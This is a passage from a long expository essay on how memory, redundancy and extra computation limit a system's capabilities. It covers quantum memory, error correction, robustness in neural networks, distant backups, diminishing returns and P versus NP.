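| Niroula and colleagues, 10¹² labels | 581 logical qubits, made from 53,100 physical ones | at least 125,000 bits, or 2.1 million with the best known method | estimate |
| *Exponential Quantum Memory Advantage for Late-Graph Smoothness and Spectral Estimation*, 2⁴⁰ sites | 4,523 logical qubits | 730 million bits | extrapolation |

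Even 730 million bits is only 91 megabytes, a tiny fraction of a one-terabyte drive. A quantum computer also needs lasers, cooling and control electronics, which these counts leave out, so for now the ordinary memory is much smaller and lighter. But the quantum computer compares better quickly as the problem grows. In the estimate by Niroula and colleagues, a hundred times as many labels require ten times as many ordinary bits but only 11% more physical qubits.

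Quantum memory can reduce the number of measurements a system needs, as well as the number of bits. *Exponential quantum advantage for learning signals with a single qubit* (2026) describes an experiment in which a qubit that kept its state throughout sensing could classify signals from far fewer samples than a simulated sensor without quantum memory. This would help a small system learn about its surroundings faster, but it is not evidence that the system could store more of what it learned.

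### When the data can be read again

The exponential savings disappear if an ordinary computer can reread the data. In Hidden Matching, a computer that could reread the labels after learning the pairs would pick any pair and look up both labels. It would need about 100 bits of working memory to store the two 50-bit positions, compared with 50 qubits for a quantum computer.

Watrous proved a general version of this in *On quantum and classical space-bounded processes with algebraic transition amplitudes*. If a quantum machine uses memory *s*, an ordinary deterministic machine can simulate it with memory that grows no faster than *s*². This holds even if the quantum machine runs for an exponentially long time and is right only slightly more often than wrong. Quantum machines can therefore reduce the memory needed to roughly its square root at most, the same limit that Savitch's theorem gives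 for guessing machines. Watrous's theorem does not contradict the results on streams, because it assumes that the input stays available on a tape that either machine can reread. *Quantum Computational Complexity* (2008) explains that this tape does not count towards the memory.

For a circuit of moderate length, Savitch's halving method works with little change. Instead of looking for one halfway configuration M that works, the computer adds up the amplitudes for all of them:

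amplitude(A → B) = Σ amplitude(A → M) × amplitude(M → B).

A circuit with 50 qubits and 1,024 gates requires ten levels of halving, and a few kilobytes are enough to store one configuration and the running totals at each level. Storing the full list of amplitudes would take 18 petabytes. However, this method needs around 10¹⁵³ steps.

Quantum algorithms may still save memory, though less of it, when the data stays available. *Space-bounded quantum state testing via space-efficient quantum singular value transformation* (2023) gives quantum algorithms that use about the square root of the memory that the best known ordinary methods need. That is the largest gap Watrous's theorem allows, though better ordinary methods could still close it.

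For an intelligent system of fixed size, quantum memory could therefore be most useful for drawing conclusions from more observations than the system can store. It would help much less with facts the system must look up repeatedly, because measuring the state to answer one question usually spoils it for the next, and Holevo's theorem limits retrieval to one bit per qubit. Zhao and colleagues get around part of this problem by turning the final quantum state into a compact classical model, which can make as many predictions as needed. The model can be small because the task depends on only a small part of the information in the data.

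### Why search gains only a square root

Quantum states are also less helpful for hard puzzles than their 2ⁿ amplitudes suggest. Fifty qubits can represent every 50-bit candidate solution at once, and a single operation can mark the correct one by reversing the sign of its amplitude. But measuring the qubits at that point would return a random candidate, with a 1 in 10¹⁵ chance of being correct. In 1996, Lov Grover found a way to increase the marked amplitude a little with each repetition. For 2⁵⁰ candidates, about 26 million repetitions are enough. At a billion repetitions per second, this would take 0.03 seconds, whereas checking every candidate separately at the same rate would take 13 days.

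No quantum algorithm can search *N* candidates with far fewer than √*N* queries unless the puzzle has some structure to exploit, as factoring does. *Local Hamiltonians in Quantum Computation* (2008) credits the proof to Bennett, Bernstein, Brassard and Vazirani, and *Lecture Notes on Quantum Algorithms for Scientific Computation* (2022) gives a version that compares a real search with one in which no candidate is marked. Each query affects only the marked candidate's part of the state, so it adds at most twice that candidate's amplitude to the difference between the two searches. The squares of all *N* amplitudes add up to 1, so a typical candidate can have an amplitude of only about 1/√*N*. After *k* queries, the two searches therefore differ by at most about 2*k*/√*N*, and the algorithm can't distinguish them until *k* is close to √*N*.

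Extra hardware also helps less in a quantum search than in an ordinary one. If a hundred quantum computers divide the candidates equally, each has a hundredth as many to search, but they finish only ten times sooner than one computer would. Giving a single computer more qubits doesn't reduce the number of queries it needs, because the proof sets a minimum that holds for a quantum memory of any size. The minds that Wilczek imagines in interstellar space would face the same limit.

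## Whether reliability needs spare matter and distance

Catalytic and quantum methods can save workspace, but a system also needs hardware to protect it from failure. Spare parts inside a machine can correct a wrong value produced by a faulty component. If a fire destroys the whole machine, recovery requires a copy somewhere else.

### Reliable machines from unreliable parts

The mathematician John von Neumann (1952), in *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, showed how to build a reliable machine out of parts that sometimes fail. His simplest method is to run three copies of a circuit on the same input and take a majority vote. If each copy is wrong with probability η, and the errors are independent, then the chance that at least two are wrong is

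3η² − 2η³.

With an error rate of 10%, this is 0.03 − 0.002, or 2.8%.

The component that counts the votes can fail too. If it gives the wrong output with probability ε, the overall error rate becomes

ε + (1 − 2ε)(3η² − 2η³).

A voter that fails 1% of the time raises the 2.8% error rate to 3.7%. One that fails 10% of the time raises it to 12.2%, which is worse than using a single copy. Repeated voting can keep errors under control only if the voter's failure rate, ε, is below 1/6. Even then, the error rate stays slightly above ε because the final answer can't be more reliable than the last voter.

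Von Neumann proved that a version of this method works for any circuit whose components fail less than 0.73% of the time. But it roughly triples the number of components for each extra step in the circuit's longest chain of operations, so a circuit whose longest chain has 20 steps would need about 3.5 billion times as many. He considered this impractical.

His second method, multiplexing, carries each signal on a bundle of many wires. The machine reads a bundle as 1 if nearly all its wires carry 1, and as 0 if nearly all carry 0. After each operation, it shuffles the wires and takes majority votes among groups of three. If 20% of the wires are wrong, one round of voting reduces that to 10.4%, a second to 3% and a third to 0.3%, as long as the voting components work. Those components can fail too, but no single component determines the answer, so a large enough bundle can make errors as rare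 as the designer wants. Gács (1986) states more generally that reliable computing with unreliable parts needs massive parallelism, and that stored information decays unless the machine actively maintains it.

### Why codes always need some redundancy

Copying is a wasteful way to protect data. At an error rate of 10%, it takes 23 copies of a bit for a majority vote to be wrong less than once in a million times. Error-correcting codes need fewer extra bits because they protect many bits together. One Hamming code adds three check bits to every four bits of data. Each check bit records whether a different group of three data bits contains an odd number of 1s. If any one of the seven bits flips, the pattern of failed checks shows which one it was.

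Claude Shannon worked out the minimum redundancy in 1948. If each stored bit flips with probability *q*, reliable storage takes at least

1 / (1 − *H*(*q*)), where *H*(*q*) = −*q* log₂ *q* − (1 − *q*) log₂(1 − *q*),

stored bits for each bit of data. That is 1.88 at an error rate of 10% and 1.09 at 1%.

This is because a decoder has to work out which errors occurred. A memory of *N* bits with a 10% error rate has about 2^(0.47*N*) likely error patterns. Telling them apart uses 0.47*N* bits of the memory's capacity and leaves 0.53*N* for data. Without redundancy, every pattern of bits would be valid data, so an error would turn one valid message into another and the decoder could not detect it.

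More reliable hardware needs less redundancy. Sandberg and colleagues point out that an energy barrier keeps a stored bit in place, and that heat pushes the bit over it with a probability proportional to e^(−*E*/*kT*), where *E* is the barrier's height. Raising the barrier by 2.3*kT* makes these errors ten times rarer. Quantum tunnelling can also flip a bit, but this becomes less likely as bits get larger and heavier. A little extra matter or cooling can therefore replace a lot of error correction.

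### The energy cost of correction

Error correction uses energy even in a reversible computer. Correcting a bit erases the information about whether it was wrong, so Landauer's limit applies. A reversible computer can postpone the erasure by moving the record of the error into a spare bit, but it must reset that bit before reusing it. At an error rate of 1%, the record holds an average of 0.08 bits of information per bit checked, and erasing that takes at least 2 × 10⁻²² joules at room temperature.

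Boykin and Roychowdhury, in *Reversible Fault-Tolerant Logic*, calculate what a complete reversible design would need. The design replaces each bit with three, then replaces each of those with three more, and so on, with extra bits for the checks. This works if gates fail less than about once in 108 operations, assuming that resetting a bit almost never fails. If gates can act only on neighbouring bits in a flat layout, the limit is one in 273. The table applies their formulas to gates that fail a tenth as often as the one-in-108 limit.

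| Levels of coding | Gates for each original gate | Bits for each original bit | Errors per operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 in 1,100 |
| 1 | 21 | 9 | 1 in 11,000 |
| 2 | 441 | 81 | 1 in 1.1 million |
| 3 | 9,261 | 729 | 1 in 11 billion |
| 4 | 194,481 | 6,561 | 1 in 10¹⁸ |

Adding levels of coding reduces errors much faster than it increases hardware, but it also produces more heat. By the lower estimate, each operation with four levels of coding would produce more than five bits of entropy, while an ordinary irreversible gate made from the same parts would produce at most 1.5 bits. A reversible computer would therefore save no energy on a computation of 10¹⁸ operations. If its gates failed only once in ten million operations, two levels would be enough, and each operation would produce at most about 0.6 bits. Reversible computing therefore saves energy on long computations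 only if the parts are very reliable to begin with.

### The overhead of quantum error correction

Quantum computers currently need much more redundancy than ordinary ones, because their parts fail more often. They also can't copy an unknown state and correct errors by majority vote among the copies. Instead, they spread one logical qubit over many entangled physical qubits and make measurements that detect errors without revealing the data.

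In an experiment published in *Nature* in 2025, Google used 101 physical qubits to store one logical qubit. The logical qubit lasted 2.4 times as long as the best physical qubit on the chip, with an error rate of 0.143% per round of correction. The code needs 2*d*² − 1 qubits for a grid *d* qubits wide, and this experiment used *d* = 7 with four additional qubits. Each increase of two in *d* cut the error rate by a factor of 2.14. If that continued, reducing errors to one in a million rounds would take a grid 27 qubits wide, or 1,457 physical qubits. Under the usual scaling rule, halving the physical error rate would reduce this to about 450.

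Other machines need fewer physical qubits per logical qubit. In late 2025, Quantinuum reported that it had made 48 error-corrected logical qubits from the 98 physical qubits in its Helios computer. But a code that uses only two physical qubits per logical qubit gives much weaker protection against errors. In Niroula and colleagues' estimate of when quantum memory would start to save space, each logical qubit needed about 91 physical ones.

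### What robustness costs a trained network

A neural network can give wrong answers even when all its hardware works. Changing an image too slightly for a person to notice can make a network misidentify what the image shows. One measure of this sensitivity is the Lipschitz constant, the largest change in the output per unit of change in the input.

Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved that fitting data smoothly can take many more parameters than fitting it at all. For *n* examples with *d* numbers each, an ordinary fit generally takes about *n* parameters, while a smooth one takes about *nd*. If a network with *p* parameters fits the data very closely, its Lipschitz constant is at least about

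√(*nd*/*p*),

ignoring constant and logarithmic factors. Halving this minimum takes four times as many parameters.

The proof works by counting functions. When the input dimension *d* is large, a smooth function gives nearly the same output for almost all random inputs. A function with Lipschitz constant *L* therefore matches *n* noisy labels with a probability of only about e^(−*nd*/*L*²). A network with *p* parameters can produce roughly e^*p* noticeably different functions, so one of them is likely to fit only if *p* is at least about *nd*/*L*².

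The theorem rests on three assumptions. The network's output has to vary smoothly with its parameters, and the parameters can't be enormous. The inputs must satisfy isoperimetry, a property that makes smooth functions of them nearly constant. Points spread evenly over a high-dimensional sphere have this property. Finally, the labels must contain noise, and the network must fit them so closely that it reproduces part of that noise. Bubeck and Sellke suggest that stopping training earlier could avoid the need for so many parameters. Training a large network and then compressing it into a small one would not avoid it unless the large network was exponentially large.

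Bubeck and Sellke also give an estimate, which they call highly speculative, for ImageNet, a collection of 14 million images. They guess that each image has an effective dimension a couple of orders of magnitude below the 200,000 numbers that encode it, which implies that a robust network needs 10 to 100 billion parameters. Robustly trained networks at the time had at most about a billion. However, they cite another estimate that puts ImageNet's effective dimension at about 40, which would require only about 560 million parameters.

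Later results make the need for very large networks less certain. In *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry*, Wu, Huang and Zhang (2022) dropped the isoperimetry assumption and proved a weaker lower bound on the Lipschitz constant, about √(*n*/*p*). For some data, about *n* parameters may therefore be enough. They also proved that in a bounded space the constant must be at least about *n*^(1/*d*), however many parameters the network has, because enough noisy examples packed close together force the output to change steeply. Both results concern the fit to the training data. *Does Order Matter* (More, Das and colleagues, 2026) connects the second result to performance on deliberately altered new data, a link that Bubeck and Sellke had left open.

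The number of parameters a robust network needs also depends on how much disturbance it must withstand. Kim, Moon and Yun (2025), in *The Cost of Robustness*, study networks that must give the right answer everywhere within some distance of each training example. They measure this distance as a fraction of the greatest possible, which is half the gap between the closest examples with different labels. For very small fractions, robustness requires essentially no extra parameters, but with 60,000 images of 784 pixels, their guarantee covers only fractions up to about one in eight million. If the fraction is one half, the first layer alone needs at least 196 neurons in the worst case, with about 154,000 connections to the input.

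Larger networks are often more robust, but the gains are gradual. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) reports that increasing parameters tenfold reduced the average success rate of attacks and distortions on image models by about 13 percentage points. *Complexity Matters* (2024) finds that larger networks tend to be more robust within a family of designs, but that size predicts little about robustness across families. Better designs can therefore provide some robustness without extra memory.

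### Copies share the disasters of their location

Extra parameters don't help if a fire destroys the computer that stores them. To guard against that, the owner needs backup copies. If each of six copies has an independent 10% risk of destruction, the formula Vallstrom uses gives a one-in-a-million chance of losing all six. The second copy reduces the risk of total loss by nine percentage points, and the sixth by less than a thousandth of a point.

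Replacing lost copies can matter more than adding new ones. Suppose the 10% risk applies every year. Without replacements, the chance that at least one of six copies survives a century is about 0.016%. If the owner restores all six at the end of each year, the chance of losing every copy within the century is about 0.01%.

These figures assume that the copies fail independently. If they share a site, and a disaster that destroys the whole site has probability *s*, the chance of losing all *n* copies is

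*s* + (1 − *s*)*q*ⁿ,

where *q* is each copy's own risk. The table uses a 10% risk for each copy and a 0.1% risk for each site.

| Number of copies | No shared risk | All at one site | Half at each of two independent sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1% | 1.1% | 1.02% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 0.11% | 0.012% |
| 6 | 0.0001% | 0.1001% | 0.0004% |

With every copy at one site, the risk of total loss never falls below 0.1%, however many copies the owner adds. Moving three of the six copies to a second site makes total loss about 250 times less likely.

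How far apart copies need to be depends on the disaster. One earthquake can destroy two buildings in the same city, one asteroid impact can destroy two cities, and the death of a star can destroy two of its planets. Each of these risks sets a minimum chance of losing every copy, which only copies farther away can lower. But identical copies can share a design flaw, and connected copies can share a computer virus, wherever they are. Using several different designs reduces that risk without extra distance.

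### Ivliev's argument for distant backups

Ivliev (2026), in *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*, argues that even an inward-looking civilization would have reason to send backups to other stars. It could keep almost all its computing at home, as in the transcension hypothesis, and still send out small automated probes with archives and the means to start rebuilding. Ivliev's test for whether this is worthwhile is

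*pV* > *c*,

where *p* is the chance per billion years of a local catastrophe that would destroy or reset a civilization without backups, *V* is the value it places on its long-term survival, and *c* is the cost of the backups as a share of its energy budget.

Ivliev estimates that sending probes to other stars would take very little energy. A ten-kilogram probe travelling at 1% of the speed of light has a kinetic energy of 4.5 × 10¹³ joules, about as much energy as the world now uses in two seconds. It would reach the nearest star beyond the Sun in about 420 years. There are about 10,000 star systems within 100 light-years, so launching a probe to each, at one a year, would take 10,000 years.

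Suppose a civilization values its survival at only one year of the world's present energy use, the chance of a catastrophe is 1%, and a probe has a 1% chance of making recovery possible (Ivliev's formula omits this last chance). The expected benefit would still be about 1,400 times the probe's kinetic energy, so the probe would easily pass the test. But that figure excludes the resources needed to build, launch and stop the probe. If rebuilding took a 100-tonne payload instead of ten kilograms, the kinetic energy alone would exceed the benefit. The argument is strongest for civilizations that place a very high value on survival.

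Ivliev accepts that the argument fails if a civilization faces no risk of local catastrophe or places no value on the long term. Otherwise, it fails only if more computing at home is worth more than backups at every level of spending. A civilization with no risk is hard to imagine, since it would have to rule out wars and failures of its own AI as well as natural disasters. Indifference to the distant future is more plausible, but Ivliev's argument requires only that some civilizations care about it.

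The test also assumes that backups do not create new dangers. Carl Sagan and William Newman warned that self-copying probes could spread out of control, and a distant colony might become a rival. Ivliev proposes that the home civilization strictly limit copying and keep the power to shut down every outpost. That would reduce the danger from runaway probes, but a faulty AI or a hostile group that gained control of the shutdown command could destroy all the backups.

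### How little expansion might be enough

Coding can replace much of the spare matter that distant backups would otherwise need. Suppose one site stores half of an archive, a second stores the other half, and a third stores a string of bits showing where the two halves differ. Any two sites can then reconstruct the whole archive. Together, the three sites store 1.5 times the archive's size, compared with twice its size for two full copies.

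Larger codes do even better, giving more safety with less spare memory by using more locations. An archive spread over ten sites, so that any eight can restore it, takes only 25% more memory than a single copy. If each site has an independent 0.1% risk of destruction, the chance of losing the archive is about one in eight million, compared with one in a million for two full copies at separate sites.

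No form of complexity could replace distance. A disaster that destroys everything in a region also destroys the state of any system located entirely there, however intricate, and the system can be rebuilt only if enough information about that state survives elsewhere. Greater intelligence could make disasters less likely, for example by predicting and deflecting asteroids, but it would have to prevent every local catastrophe to make distant backups unnecessary.

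Robustness may still require very little added mass or energy. A civilization could keep nearly all its hardware in one compact system and store a few small archives around other stars. This would protect its knowledge but not its ability to keep working without interruption. After a disaster, an archive would need machines to rebuild what was lost from local matter and energy. The archive would also be out of date by at least the travel time of light, so a mind as fast as those Cannell imagines would lose millions of years of subjective experience.

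## Whether more computation brings more capability

Unlike backups, which protect what a system can already do, extra workspace is worth having only if it lets the system do more. How much more depends heavily on the problem.

### What a thousandfold increase buys

The table compares a supercomputer that performs 10¹⁸ operations with one a thousand times larger that performs 10²¹ in the same time. It ignores constant factors.

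| Task | Steps for size *n* | Largest *n* with 10¹⁸ steps | Largest *n* with 10²¹ steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading a list | *n* | 10¹⁸ | 10²¹ |
| Multiplying two *n*-by-*n* tables | *n*^(9/4) | 100 million | 2.2 billion |
| Subset Sum | 2^(*n*/2) | 119 | 139 |
| Shortest route through *n* cities | 2ⁿ | 59 | 69 |

For reading lists, the larger machine is a thousand times as useful. For finding the exact shortest route, it adds ten cities.

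Subset Sum asks whether some of *n* given numbers add up to a target. Checking every subset takes about 2ⁿ steps. A better method splits the numbers into two halves, lists the 2^(*n*/2) possible sums of each half, and looks for one sum from each list that together make the target. This doubles the *n* a machine can handle. Achieving the same gain by checking every subset would take about 10¹⁸ copies of the machine in this case. But the lists need a lot of memory. With 100 numbers, each list has about 10¹⁵ sums and fills 9 petabytes at eight bytes per sum. Richard Schroeppel and Adi Shamir later found a version that takes about as long but stores only around 2^(*n*/4) sums, which fit in about a gigabyte for 100 numbers.

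Most of the work in a neural network is multiplying matrices (grids of numbers). The school method takes about *n*³ steps to multiply two *n* × *n* matrices. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, reports OpenAI's proof that no method can have a growth rate lower than *n*^(9/4), which a method the company released in October already achieves. For *n* = 10,000, that is a thousandth as many steps, although constant factors could cancel the gain. Nobody has a comparable proof for the last two rows of the table.

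The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis left those two rows unchanged. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) explains that the new method solves 3-SAT, and that translating the other two problems into 3-SAT adds too many variables. If 60 cities became 3,600 variables, the method would have to shrink the exponent 60-fold to break even. The method's exponent is proportional to *n* log log *n* / √(log *n*), which for a million variables is only about 3% less than *n*, ignoring constants. *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) reports that a simpler refutation appeared a month later.

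### A definition of diminishing returns

The last two rows are examples of what Vallstrom calls diminishing returns. Economists usually use the term whenever each added unit brings less than the one before. That would include √*x*, which still grows 32-fold when *x* grows a thousandfold. Vallstrom wants a definition that captures returns too small to matter, so he requires growth slower than every root. A function *f* has diminishing returns if, for every whole number *k*, there is a constant *c* such that

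*f*(*x*) ≤ *c* × *x*^(1/*k*)

for all large enough *x*. Logarithms meet this condition.

This definition of diminishing returns inverts the usual definition of a feasible problem, which is one that takes polynomial time. If a problem of size *n* takes 2ⁿ steps, then *x* steps solve problems up to size log₂ *x*. More generally, an invertible function *f* has diminishing returns exactly when a task that takes *f*⁻¹(*n*) steps is infeasible.

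Vallstrom also proves that no polynomial amount of extra work can overcome such returns. If *f* has diminishing returns and *g* grows no faster than some power, then *g*(*f*(*x*)) also has diminishing returns. For example, the cube of a logarithm grows more slowly than every root. The proof uses the fact that *f* stays below every root, including the *kn*th. If *g* grows like the *k*th power, *g*(*f*(*x*)) therefore stays below the *n*th root.

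The definition describes only what happens once *x* is large enough, and that can require a very large *x*. The natural logarithm of *x* does not fall permanently below the tenth root until *x* is about 3 × 10¹⁵. Also, *x*^0.01 does not count as having diminishing returns under this definition, although a thousandfold increase in *x* raises it by only 7%.

### Why super-AIs might leave the galaxy alone

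Vallstrom finds diminishing returns in many places. Life satisfaction rises roughly with the logarithm of income, so each doubling of income adds about the same amount. Wealthy countries often gain very little well-being by using more materials. Studies he cites find logarithmic returns in research too. He also includes spare copies, although their benefit levels off even faster than a logarithm because a probability can't exceed 1.

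Vallstrom then argues that diminishing returns encourage cooperation. Hadza hunters in Tanzania killed large game only about once every 37 hunting days in the wet season. A hunter with a large kill gains little from eating the last of it, but may gain a lot from a neighbour who shares on another day. In his simulations, agents offer each other larger shares when returns diminish than when returns are proportional. He expects the same pressure to act on AIs that satisfy the conditions for evolution.

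A cooperative civilization would need a good reason to build something as disruptive as a Kardashev type III society, which uses the energy of a whole galaxy. If more material always brings diminishing benefits, it may never have such a reason. Vallstrom offers this as a possible explanation of the Fermi paradox.

In a footnote, Vallstrom connects extra room with solving hard problems. A civilization could solve a 3-SAT problem with *n* variables by setting one variable to true in one copy of the problem and to false in another, sending each copy to a new colony, and repeating until every colony had a single case to check. If the number of colonies could keep doubling at a steady pace, this would take polynomial time. But each colony takes up space, and for 100 variables, colonies four light-years apart would fill a sphere 27 billion light-years in radius. Vallstrom concludes that if P ≠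 NP, there cannot be infinitely many accessible dimensions to expand into.

He allows some exceptions, mostly related to long-term survival. As the universe expands, a few large clusters of galaxies might be more useful than many small ones, and super-AIs might interfere with the formation of stars or black holes to waste less energy. He suggests that physicists may not know enough to say. He also thinks everything may eventually have diminishing returns. He does not discuss undiscovered kinds of complexity.

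### Whether every goal levels off

The conclusion is much broader than the examples. The income studies measure individual satisfaction. Doubling one person's income adds only a little satisfaction, but doubling a society's resources could support twice as many equally satisfied people. Returns can grow in proportion to resources for any goal measured by counting separate things, such as people.

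A machine a thousand times larger can also solve a thousand separate hard problems in the time the smaller machine takes to solve one of the same size. Returns diminish only for a civilization that wants to solve ever larger hard problems exactly. Even building a copy of its computers around each of 100 billion stars would raise *n*, the size of the largest problem it could solve, by only about 37.

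Small benefits can also justify expansion if it takes little enough energy. In an appendix, Vallstrom describes a plan for colonizing the Milky Way in about 500,000 years at a tenth of the speed of light, and mentions probes weighing two grams. Accelerating one would take about a fiftieth as much energy as accelerating Ivliev's ten-kilogram probe. If such a probe could stop at its destination and copy itself, even a logarithmic benefit would justify using that energy. Vallstrom's explanation therefore depends less on diminishing returns than on cooperative civilizations choosing to leave the galaxy alone, and evidence about human satisfaction does little to show whether they would.

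### Small advantages and easy cases

*Complexity no Bar to AI*, an essay by Gwern, disputes each step of a related argument that AI will never become very powerful. The argument is that most problems an intelligent agent faces are computationally hard, so even the best agent can solve only slightly larger ones than its rivals, which brings only slightly larger rewards.

One reply is that a small advantage can decide a contest. In chess, a player rated *d* points above an opponent has an expected score of

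1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)).

In 2016 the best chess program had a rating of 3,358, and Magnus Carlsen's peak was 2,882. The program would be expected to score 94% in a single game against him. Ignoring draws, it would win a five-game match 99.8% of the time.

In chess, too, returns depend on what one measures. Suppose each doubling of computation adds 60 points to a player's rating. The rating then grows logarithmically, so it has diminishing returns by Vallstrom's definition. But every 60 points multiply the odds of winning by about 1.41, so the odds grow roughly as the square root of computation, which does not have diminishing returns by the same definition. Vallstrom's theorem does not rule this out, because the odds are an exponential function of the rating. With a thousand times as much computation, the player would beat its former self about 97% of the time.

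But if both rivals expand equally, neither gains an advantage. Competition can therefore push civilizations to gather matter even when the extra computing doesn't solve any important new problem. A civilization with no rivals would not have this motive.

Another reply is that many real problems are much easier than the worst case. According to the table, 10¹⁸ steps guarantee the shortest route through 59 cities, but *Complexity no Bar to AI* reports exact solutions for up to 85,900 cities. It also cites a planning problem that translates into a logic puzzle like 3-SAT, with 20 million variables and 70 million conditions. A program solved the puzzle in under 15 seconds, not counting the translation.

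Modern solvers can do this because useful problems tend to have structure. A solver makes a guess, follows its consequences, and if it reaches a contradiction, works out which guesses caused it. It then adds a condition that keeps the same mistake from repeating. In *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 2026), the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow predicts that no version of the new 3-SAT algorithm will ever beat this approach.

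Some useful problems lack such structure. Cryptographers choose problems whose typical cases are hard. Naam, whose work the essay criticizes, gives the example of computational chemistry, where exact simulations remain impractical even though a dollar now buys trillions of times more computing than in the 1950s. The essay answers that approximations are often good enough and that quantum computers might help.

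Naam also argues that if the difficulty of designing a mind grows with the square of its intelligence, an AI twice as intelligent as its designers could design one only 70% as intelligent as itself. The essay replies that this can't be literally true, because the AI could simply copy itself. It also objects that Naam assumes a fixed amount of computation, when a powerful agent could get more. The second objection is fair for a forecast about AI, but it doesn't answer Naam's argument for a system that cannot expand.

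### How good an approximation can be

The essay also argues that agents rarely need perfect answers. One method found a tour of 1,904,711 cities around the world that is at most 0.0474% longer than the shortest possible. But a method that works well on one problem may not be guaranteed to work well on others, and the Unique Games Conjecture is about such guarantees.

In a unique game, each of many variables takes one of *k* values. Each condition links two variables, and any value for one leaves exactly one permitted value for the other. If all the conditions can hold at once, the game is easy to solve by trying each value for one variable and following the conditions from there. The computer scientist Subhash Khot conjectured in 2002 that the game becomes NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as any NP-complete problem, as soon as a small fraction of conditions have to fail. Under his conjecture,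 with enough possible values, it is NP-hard even to tell a game in which 99% of the conditions can hold from one in which at most 1% can. According to Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026), the problem can be extremely hard even for someone who would accept a poor approximation.

OpenAI's proof in October 2026 settled the conjecture, and with it the limits of approximation for many other problems. One is Max Cut, the problem of dividing a network's points into two groups so that as many links as possible run between them. A 1995 method by Michel Goemans and David Williamson places the points on a high-dimensional sphere, with linked points as far apart as possible overall, and slices the sphere in half at random. The slice separates two linked points at an angle θ with probability θ/π. Their link also contributes (1 − cos θ)/2 to a total that no division can exceed.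 That probability is always at least 0.878 times that contribution, so on average the method achieves at least 87.8% of the best possible result.

Guaranteeing any higher percentage is now known to be NP-hard. Aaronson quotes the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who notes that OpenAI also proved this kind of limit for Max Cut and for all constraint problems without relying on unique games.

Extra computation is less valuable for Max Cut because a perfect answer would cut at most 14% more links than the guarantee already provides. It could help much more with finding the largest group of people in a network who all know one another. No polynomial-time method can guarantee even a modest fraction of the best answer to that problem unless P = NP, so a new resource that made exact answers easy to compute would matter far more there.

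Assuming P ≠ NP, these results rule out a guarantee for every case, but they don't show that a typical case is hard. A delivery company, for example, needs good routes only for its own customers.

### What P versus NP would change

The P versus NP question was still open in early December 2026. If P = NP, some method solves every NP-complete problem in polynomial time. Whether anyone could use it would depend on the polynomial, since *n*¹⁰⁰ steps are too many even for *n* = 2. With a method that took *n*³ steps, a machine performing a billion steps per second could solve problems with 1,000 variables in one second, instead of about 30 with a method that takes 2ⁿ steps.

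Such a method would also make additional hardware more useful, because a machine a thousand times larger would multiply the *n* it could handle by ten instead of adding ten to it. The best imaginable algorithm would therefore let a fixed machine do far more, but it would also strengthen the reason to buy another, so better methods replace hardware only for problems of a given size.

Vallstrom writes that P ≠ NP is equivalent to diminishing returns for algorithms that solve NP-complete problems. Strictly, this requires a looser definition of diminishing returns, which he gives in an appendix, because problems of some sizes could be easy even if P ≠ NP. Nor would P ≠ NP imply that these problems take exponential time. An algorithm that took *n*^(log₂ *n*) steps would be slower than any polynomial-time algorithm for large enough *n*, but for *n* = 100 it would take about 2 × 10¹³ steps. A machine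 running a billion steps per second could finish in five and a half hours, whereas 2¹⁰⁰ steps would take it 40 trillion years.

The proof of VP ≠ VNP, the algebraic version of the question, leaves a gap of this kind. Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) reports that Anthropic proved that computing the permanent of an *n*-by-*n* table takes at least 2 raised to a multiple of (log *n*)^(4/3) steps. If that multiple were 1, the minimum would exceed *n*³ only for tables with more than about 134 million rows. The best known general method takes around 2ⁿ steps, and the number actually needed could be anywhere between the two.

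Fortnow thinks the practical importance of P = NP is shrinking. In theory, P = NP would let a computer find any proof that is not too long, but AI now finds many such proofs without relying on P = NP. In 2022 Fortnow thought it would be a long time before AI could fill in and check the details of his papers. Less than five years later, he asks what P = NP would make possible, apart from breaking codes, that people can't do by other means. He still doubts that AI will settle P versus NP on its own, because he thinks the problem requires new techniques.

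### Measured gains from more computation

AI systems provide direct evidence on how performance rises with computation. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that a language model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next word, falls roughly in proportion to

*C*^(−0.05),

where *C* is the amount of training computation. A thousand times as much computation therefore reduces the loss by about 29%. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, describe such rules as highly predictive over a limited range, though some simple ones have broken down.

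They estimate that effective compute grows at least tenfold a year. Each year, computing per dollar grows about 1.5-fold, spending on hardware grows 2.5-fold, and better methods multiply effective compute by three. A system that could not change its hardware would keep only the gain from better methods, which is about 45% of the total measured in doublings. If capability grew with the logarithm of effective compute, such a system would improve a little under half as fast as today's AI, provided researchers could keep finding better methods without larger machines to test them on.

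It is uncertain whether capability grows logarithmically with computation. Genewein and colleagues note that if each equal step in capability takes ten times as much computation, exponential growth in computing produces only linear progress, but if capability grows in proportion to computation, progress is exponential too. They cite an international review that found that improvement on many benchmarks has sped up in recent years and that scores on many of them are nearing the maximum.

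Benchmarks can't easily settle the question, because percentage scores can't rise above 100. These scores must eventually level off, so by Vallstrom's definition they show diminishing returns even if the systems keep improving just as fast. One remedy, benchmark stitching, estimates the difficulty of many tests and the ability of many models together, so that older models tested on easy benchmarks and newer ones tested on hard benchmarks can be placed on a single scale. A one-unit gain on that scale still has no fixed practical value.

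A small rise in a score can make much longer tasks feasible. Suppose an AI agent gets each step of a task right 99% of the time, and one mistake ruins the task. It has an even chance of completing 69 steps. At 99.9%, it has an even chance of completing 693, about ten times as many. The difference would be smaller if the agent could notice and correct some of its mistakes.

The value of a result can also change while the score stays the same. According to Genewein and colleagues, the price of reaching a fixed benchmark score has fallen by a factor of 5 to 13 a year. Even if the cost of computing fell only fourfold a year, an AI workload that costs a billion dollars today would cost under a thousand in ten years. Far more people could then afford to use the AI, though it would be no more capable. Conversely, a system may solve a famous problem, as OpenAI's did with the Exponential Time Hypothesis,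 without making any practical task easier.

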